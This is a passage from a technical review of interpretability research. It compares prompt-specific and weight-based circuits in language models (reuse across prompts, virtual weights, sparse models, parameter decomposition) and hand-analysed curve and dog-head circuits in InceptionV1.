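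Suppose switching off a model's addition circuit lowers its addition accuracy by 60 points, while switching off the circuit for one of the other five tasks lowers addition accuracy by 35 points on average. The gap is 25 points. If the gap were close to zero, researchers would learn little from the circuit about how the model does addition in particular.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
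|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Neither kind of circuit is both consistent and specific. The high reuse of heads and blocks also depends on the 50 per cent rule. Under EAP-IG, mean reuse drops to 60.8 per cent if a unit must appear in 85 per cent of the prompts' circuits, and to 38.5 per cent if it must appear in all of them.

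In the two Gemma models, the pattern arises because circuits found with EAP-IG consist almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5 and 98.5 per cent). Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top tenth of these 234 units has about 23. Such a circuit contains nearly all the model's MLP blocks, so it will be nearly the same on any prompt of any task.

MLP blocks dominate circuits less in other models. In Llama-3.2-3B they make up at most 41 per cent of a circuit, although they are only about 4 per cent of the units. Li and Subramani found 17 units that belonged to all six task circuits in this model, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the token that marks the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. All three therefore seem to have general functions.

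Li and Subramani also compared the tasks in pairs and switched off only the units that one task did not share with the other. For addition, this removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition but only 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, switching off the units that seemed exclusive to a task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

These results weaken the case for inferring a shared algorithm from overlapping circuits. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share 78 per cent of their attention heads, which Merullo and colleagues (2024) took as a sign that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that overlap would also be high if every task needed the shared parts. They add that this need not be a failure of circuit analysis. A model may well develop general machinery for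 many tasks, and that machinery is worth studying too.

The reuse of neurons is low, but well above what chance would produce. The model with the fewest neurons in the study has 229,376, and each prompt's circuit contains about 23,000 of them. Even if only 3.9 per cent of these belong to the task circuit, that is still roughly 900 neurons. If each circuit were a random tenth of the model's neurons, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 prompts.

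Switching off the recurring neurons usually reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons, and the difference was larger than for heads and blocks. The exception was IOI, where switching off the neuron circuit did not change accuracy, perhaps because the task depends mainly on attention.

Li and Subramani tested whether sparse features combine the strengths of neurons with those of heads and blocks, using features from sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. The feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than the neuron circuits. Their specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the model's normal accuracy, against 29.7 per cent for neurons and no gap for heads and blocks. The test covered only one model and one set of autoencoders, but it does not support the idea that better units alone would turn single-prompt circuits into a description of the task.

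### Circuits for one answer

Wu and Barez object to task circuits for another reason, which would apply even if the circuits were consistent and specific. A circuit for IOI explains a skill, but not why a model chose option A when a user asked about a patient with leg pain. They therefore look for a "query circuit", a small set of edges in the original model that reproduces its answer to one prompt.

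EAP-IG works badly on a single prompt. Circuits of 1,000 edges found this way recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on an IOI prompt, whereas a task circuit of the same size recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients, which averages out over many prompts, and to scoring edges one at a time, which misses their combined effects.

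Their remedy is to score the edges on the original prompt and on nine paraphrases, build a circuit from each of the ten sets of scores, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original prompt. They measure the match as

faithfulness = 1 − |model's score − circuit's score| / |model's score − corrupted score|

and set negative results to 0. If the model scores 0.8 on the prompt and 0.3 on the corrupted version, a circuit that scores 0.6 has a faithfulness of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The usual measure rewards a circuit for outdoing the model, whereas this one counts any departure from the model's score as an error.

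Circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1.3 per cent) reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions. EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same faithfulness when it used the scores from the original prompt alone.

When the best of ten circuits is chosen by its output, it may get the answer right by luck. Wu and Barez checked for this with one IOI prompt, using other IOI prompts in place of paraphrases and 500 edges per circuit. They found 66 edges that appeared in all of the resulting circuits and in the task circuit, far more than chance would produce. They also tested 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small was strongly biased towards "he" or "she". Removing the gender features found in the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, against 0.23 for the worst circuit. The better circuits therefore contain more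 of what produces the bias, but removing their gender features leaves most of it in place. The gap in probability between the two pronouns was 0.542, and even the best circuits reduced it by only 0.063.

The 66 shared edges suggest that circuits for different prompts vary around a common core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in attribution graphs. Its graphs trace the output of a linear probe instead of the model's next word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether a text has some property. The paper's four probes detected toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and the need for reasoning over several steps.

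In Gemma-2-2B, the graphs for 100 prompts differed considerably, but the features that best predicted a probe's output appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. One first-layer feature, which responds to insults about a person's intelligence, appeared in about half of the toxicity prompts. Palit and colleagues conclude that many different circuits converge on one core.

That conclusion may be too strong. A random feature is an easy baseline to beat, because most transcoder features are active on few texts. Some of the recurring features also seem to reflect the dataset rather than the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it probably responds to film reviews. A feature for reasoning appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts and in none of the graphs for simple recall. It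 responds to phrases such as "formal or casual", which are typical of the reasoning questions. A core may recur only because prompts written for the same purpose resemble each other.

The same study shows that even one prompt can have more than one circuit, depending on what the researcher wants to explain. Palit and colleagues drew one graph for the toxicity probe and another for the next word. When they switched off the features found only in the probe's graph, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. When they switched off those found only in the next-word graph, the word changed every time and the toxicity score hardly changed.

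### How much depends on the unit

Li and Subramani's reuse figure of 88.6 per cent is mostly compatible with Franco and colleagues' finding that IOI has no single circuit, because the two studies count different things. Li and Subramani check whether the same heads and blocks matter on each prompt, while Franco and colleagues also check what those parts send to each other. For example, the name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 small would count as reused in the sentences about Justin and Kelly, even though it finds the two names by different means. Consistent with this, Franco and colleagues' families were most distinct when they compared circuits at the finest level.

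Wu and Barez's circuits have 500 edges each, and 66 of those edges (13 per cent) appear in every circuit. In Li and Subramani's tasks, 38.5 per cent of a prompt's heads and blocks recurred in every prompt of the same task. The comparison is rough because the models, methods and circuit sizes differ, but two prompts can easily share most of their heads and far fewer of the connections between them.

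The choice of unit does not fully explain these results. Rai and colleagues also built their circuits from heads and blocks, but only 3 of their 21 pairs for IOI transferred in both directions. One likely reason is that they deliberately varied the prompts, which made their tasks broader. Another is that overlap is a poor guide to behaviour. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both, so circuits that transfer can differ only modestly in their edges from circuits that don't.

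The extraction method affects the circuit even when the units are the same. Li and Subramani's two methods, applied to the same task in the same model, produced circuits of heads and blocks with an average overlap of 0.23. The circuits EAP-IG produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.16.

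Noise is harder to rule out. Wu and Barez scored edges on paraphrases of the same prompt and obtained circuits of very different quality for that prompt, so two prompts could yield different circuits even if the model treated them identically. Noise probably contributes to the low reuse of neurons, since a scoring error can push a neuron out of the top tenth on one prompt and into it on the next. But noise cannot account for all of the variation, because random errors would not sort GPT-2's circuits by the order of the names, or group addition problems in a way that matches the model's accuracy.

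To separate noise from real differences, researchers would need to extract several circuits for each prompt and check whether circuits for different prompts differ more than circuits for the same prompt do. They would need to repeat this for each kind of unit, using the same model and the same set of prompts.

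## Attempts to read prompt-independent circuits from the weights

Comparing circuits from many prompts is an indirect way to learn how a model works in general, because it covers only the prompts someone chose. A model's weights are the same on every prompt, so a circuit read from the weights would hold for all of them. Researchers had already read circuits from the weights by hand in image-recognition networks, and Elhage and colleagues had done so in language models with one attention layer and no MLP blocks. Transcoders seemed to make this possible in larger language models too.

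### Virtual weights between features

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument for transcoders in a study of GPT-2 small. Connections through an ordinary MLP block change with the input, but the direct connection between two transcoder features depends only on a decoder vector and an encoder vector, which are the same for every input. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance. If one feature was the main cause of another's activation on one prompt, it should activate that feature again on the next, unless newly active features suppress it.

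A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, which have to be added up first. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t as an inner product:

V(s→t) = ( Σ W_dec(s→ℓ) ) · W_enc(t)

The virtual weight sums over the same layers as an attribution graph's edge, but includes only the direct path along the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the source writes (0.5, 0.1) at one layer and (0.3, −0.2) at the next, for a total of (0.8, −0.1). If the target's encoder vector is (1, −1), the virtual weight is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Ignoring normalisation, a source with activation 2 then adds 1.8 to the target's pre-activation through this path on any prompt.

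In principle, a researcher could compute these weights once for every pair of features and obtain a complete wiring diagram of the replacement model, though not of the original. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer research model, which has 10 million features, the diagram would have nearly 50 trillion entries.

### Interference

Most virtual weights are small, but many of the large ones have no apparent meaning. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features those weights linked it to were hard to interpret or had no clear connection to games.

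They attribute this to interference. All features read from and write to the same residual stream, so any two will have some virtual weight between them. If the two are never active on the same text, the weight has no effect, however large it is. Some large weights would arise by chance. Two random unit vectors in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03, but the largest among 50 trillion random pairs would be about 0.25.

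To see how common the problem is, the researchers sampled 1,000 features from their addition graphs and computed all their incoming and outgoing connections. They checked which pairs of connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this text. Some of these pairs may be active together in rarer text, so the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

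### Weighting by co-activation

An obvious remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions, the expected residual attribution (ERA) and the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

ERA = V(s→t) · E[ 1(a_t > 0) · a_s ]

TWERA = V(s→t) · E[ a_t · a_s ] / E[ a_t ]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, E is the average over all tokens in a large sample of text, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise.

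Suppose the target is active on 10 per cent of tokens, always with an activation of 2, and the source is active on half of those tokens with an activation of 3. If the virtual weight is 0.2, the source adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the target on 5 per cent of all tokens. ERA averages this over all tokens, so it is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. TWERA averages it over only the tokens where the target is active, so it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A rare target therefore gets a low ERA but not necessarily a low TWERA. TWERA also gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because features often activate weakly on unrelated things.

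| Connection | Virtual weight | Active together | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | 0.9 | never | 0 | 0 |
| Working connection | 0.2 | 5% of tokens | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Source that always silences the target | −0.9 | never | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes a lot of noise. When the researchers sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Another feature for saying the name of a game and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out.

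The last row of the table shows the main drawback, which is that the correction can delete real inhibitory connections. Suppose the target's other inputs add up to 2 and its threshold is 1, so it would normally be on. A source with activation 3 and a virtual weight of −0.9 contributes −2.7, which brings the total to −0.7 and switches the target off. If this happens whenever the source is active, the two features are never active together, and both scores are 0, as they are for interference. Haiku's "known answer" features inhibit its "can't answer" features in roughly this way. If the inhibition were complete on every text, the correction would delete the connection that explains why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is another form of the problem attribution graphs have with inactive features. To tell inhibition from interference, a researcher would have to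 switch off the source and see whether the target comes on.

TWERA can also give high scores to very weak connections. If a source is active at 40 whenever the target is active, a virtual weight of 0.01 gives a TWERA of 0.4, more than the working connection in the table. The researchers found many tiny weights with high scores. Two features may be active together because the same texts activate both, so a high score is weak evidence that one activates the other. The scores also depend on the text used for the averages, so they no longer come from the weights alone.

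### Attention and narrow features

Virtual weights leave out everything that attention heads carry from one token position to another. This matters even for circuits that are close to a general rule, such as one that Ge and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The circuit controls a feature that is active inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket activates this feature, mostly through a single attention head, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses it through the same head. The head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, but its attention to the opening bracket fades as the text continues, and the size of the contributions varies. On texts such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the opening-bracket feature supplied about 103 per cent of the inside-bracket feature's activation at the 2 and 314 per cent at the 3. The figures exceed 100 per cent because other inputs,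 such as the closing bracket at the 3, cancel part of the contribution.

Researchers could compute a separate global weight for each attention head. According to Ameisen and colleagues, each weight would be of little use without an explanation of when that head attends where, and it would leave out routes that pass through several heads in a row.

Another obstacle is that many features are too narrow to recur. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, as a general "say during" feature would be. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary of features can replace one broad feature with several specific ones. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which might leave a feature for US cities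 except New York and Los Angeles.

Feature splitting multiplies the connections in a global circuit. If one concept splits into 12 features and another into 10, one link between the concepts becomes 120 links between features. Each of these links is active on fewer texts, so it also has a lower ERA. Researchers merge similar features by hand in an attribution graph, but a grouping that suits one prompt may not suit the next. A smaller CLT would have broader features but would capture less of what the model does.

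Ge and colleagues had the same difficulty with indirect object identification. The model used the same attention heads but completely different features for two prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. The researchers concede that their analysis is specific to certain inputs and may not generalise, which they call "a trade-off between granularity and universality". The results on "during" are consistent with that trade-off, at least for transcoders.

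### Addition across 10,000 prompts

Global weights have worked best on a task small enough to cover completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, with a few million possible connections instead of trillions. Most connections made sense without any correction for co-activation.

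The circuits read from the weights form a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Features for the two numbers feed lookup features, such as the one for 6 + 9, and these feed features for properties of the sum. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. Haiku and the 18-layer model have similar families of features, but those in the 18-layer model are less precise. The 18-layer model also gets slightly fewer sums right (98.6 per cent, against 100 per cent for Haiku).

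The researchers can also explain why the lookup features have to exist. Suppose a feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its pre-activation p would be one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, so

p(1+4) + p(2+3) = p(1+3) + p(2+4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the feature is on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, and the feature wrongly switches on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect a sum in a single step, so the model needs an intermediate one. Unlike anything in an attribution graph, this conclusion holds for every pair of numbers.

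Restricting the analysis to addition removes most of the pairs of features that are never active together, because every feature left in the diagram is used on the task. A grid of 100 by 100 sums also shows exactly when each feature is active, so the researchers didn't have to guess its meaning from samples of text. When they did rely on such samples, they made numerous mistakes, such as taking a lookup feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5.

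The result is still narrower than a global circuit. The connections come from the weights, but prompts in one fixed format determined which features to include. The diagram also omits how attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign.

Ameisen and colleagues mention one success outside arithmetic. In Haiku, the global inputs to the "harmful requests" features include features for many specific categories of harm. No grid can describe these features exactly. It probably helped that the researchers needed only the inputs to one group of features and could easily recognise a plausible answer. They mostly found global connections difficult to understand.

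### Models trained with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that researchers using CLTs have to go back to single prompts because the global weights are noisy. The team, at OpenAI, instead trains models that have few connections from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they keep fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many channels of the residual stream.

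The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model made it much worse at the task.

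The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues still used the task's prompts to find this circuit, but they also asked whether the weights alone would have been enough. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. They are optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit without task data, but less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied in detail. The main components have 100 connections in the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and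 283 in the circuit that counts nested brackets, which has more than 1,200 others in parts left out of the description.

The bracket circuit did predict behaviour on new kinds of input, as a general explanation should. To estimate how deeply a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the sparse model treat a flat list as nested, which the circuit also predicts.

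These three circuits are favourable examples, which the researchers chose because they looked simple. Each took one person about a day of work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its ability and interpretability, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They expect that sparse models will never match the most capable dense ones.

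To apply the method to an existing model, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. The experiments show that the two models share some representations, but they don't show that the models have the same circuits.

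Sparse models also let researchers study one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied two tests of whether a single weight has an explanation. Zero weights need none, and a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed in sparse models, including one of Gao and colleagues' models, but not in dense ones. But a weight can take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining it in one context may not explain it in all.

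### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for better units inside a trained model's weights without changing the model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reasons that if training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Singular value decomposition, a long-established way to split a matrix into simpler parts, cannot separate mechanisms in superposition and works on only one layer at a time, according to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). That paper introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which learns components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one input.

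Early versions worked mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The work was led by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

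Each subcomponent measures how much of one direction v is in its input and writes a proportional amount along another direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Subcomponents marked as unimportant must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. This is stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as important. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the training program tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

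Under this requirement, the subcomponents that explain one input must not disturb the explanation of another, so that explanations of single inputs can be added up. Otherwise, the method could create a separate component for every text in the training data and use only that component on that text, which would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about the model. If set A accounts for the output on one text and set B for the output on a second, A and B together should give the right output on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations in this way, first for narrow kinds of text and eventually for the whole model.

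The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 are ever meaningfully used, and an average of 205 are important for a given token. With all 38,912 subcomponents switched on, the model's prediction loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones switched on, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

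Feature splitting does not seem to occur in this decomposition. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (by a slightly different count). In per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same model, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The researchers report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, all of them small. Ge and colleagues' trade-off may therefore be partly due to transcoders and not only to the models.

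The method also covers part of the attention computation that virtual weights leave out. It splits the query and key matrices, which a head uses to compute its attention scores, into subcomponents. The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of subcomponents interacts at each distance between tokens, using only the weights and the usual sign of each activation, which they took from data. One pair, active on nearly every token, interacts strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones, in several heads at once. This suggests that the pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. When the researchers switched off the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Switching off the other query subcomponents they tested did not have this effect.

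The hope of combining explanations depends on the output barely changing when any combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents is altered, and this is the method's weak point. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83, where 0 means identical. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, or even desirable, since an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect that substantially more is achievable.

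So far they have used the subcomponents mostly like transcoder features, to draw attribution graphs for a few prompts and behaviours. They acknowledge that these graphs show how information flows between subcomponents but do not yet explain the calculations that connect them. The compute required is a further limit. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces it substantially by decomposing a model only for a chosen set of data, but the method then recovers only the mechanisms that process that data.

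## Hand analysis of circuits in image-recognition networks

In 2020 and 2021, a group based mainly at OpenAI published a series of articles in the online machine-learning journal *Distill* about circuits they had worked out by hand from the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. Google researchers designed the network in 2014 to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It has around 10,000 channels, which the articles call neurons. The series overview, *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020), proposed going through these neurons one by one.

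The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims, which its authors called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each is a direction in a layer's activations, and often simply one neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

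They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim, having seen a couple of simple features in several networks of different designs. One was the curve detector. The other, which they had not expected, responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and seems to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Most of the detailed evidence for the first two claims comes from the curve detectors.

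### What a curve detector responds to

The weight between two neurons is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know what either neuron responds to. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied what ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, respond to. Each neuron responds to curves at one orientation with a radius of roughly 60 pixels, and together the ten cover most orientations.

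The researchers first used feature visualisation, a method that adjusts the pixels of an image until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. The resulting images always contained curves, even when the method also rewarded variety. But a neuron might also respond weakly to other features, which these images would not reveal, so the researchers also looked at how one neuron, number 379, responded to real photographs.

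Many of the photographs that activated this neuron most strongly were of clocks. To check that it was responding to curves rather than clocks, the researchers multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight and made images of the results, which showed curves. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves, but weak activations were far more common and harder to classify. Weighted by the size and frequency of activations, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the neuron's activity. The researchers attribute the rest to noisy images and to faint curves missed in the sorting. They therefore have good evidence about what makes the neuron fire strongly, but less about the rest of its range.

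Photographs don't come with a measured radius or orientation, so the researchers also drew their own curves. Some of these drawings raised the neurons' activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Colour made little difference. As a control, the researchers drew angles, which excited the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as they rounded the corner. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

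### The curve circuit, layer by layer

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds these detectors:

1. The first two layers detect edges at particular angles.
2. The third layer combines edges into lines and small curves.
3. The fourth layer combines lines into early curve detectors. These respond to curves at one orientation, and also weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees.
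4. The fifth layer combines lines and early curves into the ten full detectors, which no longer have the weak second response.

The last step shows what the researchers meant by reading an algorithm from the weights. A neuron in the fifth layer computes

pre-activation = bias + Σ (weight × activation below)

activation = max(0, pre-activation)

The sum covers every channel in the layer below and every position in a five-by-five grid, so 25 weights connect each pair of channels. The weights between an early curve detector and a full one at the same orientation, when displayed as a picture, form a curve of positive values surrounded by small negative values or zeros. The full detector is excited when a piece of curve, bending the right way, appears at each point along the larger curve.

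Suppose that the grid were only three by three and that the full detector responded to an arch:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An arch in the image gives the early detector an activation of 2 at each of the three positions with positive weights. Together, these activations contribute 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 to the full detector. If the same three pieces lie in a row along the bottom, they contribute 3 × −0.1 × 2 = −0.6, and without other inputs or a bias the full detector stays at zero.

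The weights vary regularly with the early detector's orientation relative to the full detector. If the early detector is rotated slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two line up better. If it faces the opposite way, the weights are negative at every point along the curve. These negative weights can remove the weak second response. In the example, pieces of curve that bend the wrong way might still give the matching early detector an activation of 0.4 at each of the three positions, which adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. They give the opposing early detector an activation of 2 at each position, which adds 3 × (−0.5) × 2 = −3. The total is −2.4, so the full detector stays off.

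When the full detector's orientation changes, the whole pattern of weights rotates with it. The researchers call this equivariance. An analyst who understands one of the ten detectors therefore largely understands the other nine.

Olah and colleagues' pictures of the weights leave out one step in the network. InceptionV1 compresses the channels from the layer below into a smaller set, sets negative values to zero, and then applies a five-by-five grid of weights. Olah and colleagues multiply the compression weights by the grid weights, which ignores the middle step.

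### Writing the weights by hand

To test their understanding, the researchers rebuilt the circuit without training. Olah wrote a short program that set the weights of an empty network using the algorithm they had described, without copying the original weights, and Cammarata later extended it. The artificial network has hundreds of neurons in five layers and around 50,000 weights. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial curve detectors respond much like the natural ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations.

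Few explanations of a circuit in a language model have faced a test like this one. Ablation can show that a part matters even if the analyst has misunderstood what it does, but a misunderstood algorithm would probably not work when written from scratch. The description is still incomplete, because the artificial detectors handle colour and texture less well than the originals. It could also be wrong, since a different algorithm might produce similar responses to drawn curves. The main evidence against this is that the algorithm matches the circuit's larger weights, but the circuit also has many smaller weights whose role the researchers don't know.

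### Dog heads and cars

ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for detecting them. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. In the last step, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

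The positions of the weights make sense here too. A head excites a head-and-neck neuron only when it is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways join, the regions of positive weight extend in different directions for the two orientations, so the snout ends up at the same point. The network could instead have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. When the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, so the pathways affect its answers even though some more direct routes to the final neurons bypass them. However, no test of this circuit was as thorough as writing the curve detectors by hand.

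The third example is a car detector in mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network. Three neurons in the layer below respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, respectively. The weights from the window neuron are positive at the top of the grid, and those from the wheel neuron are positive at the bottom, so the car detector responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of having a single car neuron. This is an early example of superposition.

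### Why the circuits held for every image

*Visualizing Weights* (2021), another article in the series, compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. The comparison fits convolutional networks particularly well because they apply the same grid of weights at every position in every image. An early curve detector with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the full detector adds 1 to the full detector's pre-activation on any photograph. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, which are a main reason the edges of an attribution graph change from prompt to prompt.

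Hand analysis was also easier because many neurons in the early layers respond to only one kind of pattern. The curve family consists of ten neurons, and their inputs are mostly other recognisable line and curve detectors. Ameisen and colleagues, who studied transcoder features in language models, had to work with millions of units whose connections were unclear.

The researchers read the connections between neurons from the weights alone, but they still used images to find out what each neuron responds to. The weights give the direct effect of one layer on the next, but not always the effect over several layers, because a neuron whose pre-activation is negative passes nothing on, and which neurons those are depends on the image. The circuits are still global, but they do not describe the whole network. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope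 than statements about a model's behaviour.

### Why the work stalled

Olah and colleagues already knew that polysemantic neurons would be a problem. One such neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single grid of weights between them stands for 25 possible connections, and an analyst cannot separate them by looking at the weights. Such neurons are a particular obstacle in the later layers. Bozoukov (2025) says in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* that they limited the original circuit analysis there.

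Neurons in later layers can be hard to name even when they have one meaning. One neuron in the sixth layer looked like an upward-facing curve detector with odd responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. According to *Curve Detectors*, whether to call this a curve or an object is partly a matter of judgement.

The work was also slow. The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They argue that this overstates the effort required, since they had understood the basics at first glance and a few seconds with the right pictures usually reveals a family's main function. But a first impression falls short of a circuit checked by rewriting its weights, and InceptionV1 is small by later standards. By the end of 2021 Olah was also working on language models and had co-authored the paper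 by Elhage and colleagues on very small transformers.

### Units in larger vision models

Scale alone might have solved the problem of polysemantic neurons, since a network with more neurons has less need to store several features in one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* with more than 1,900 people recruited online. Each participant saw images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

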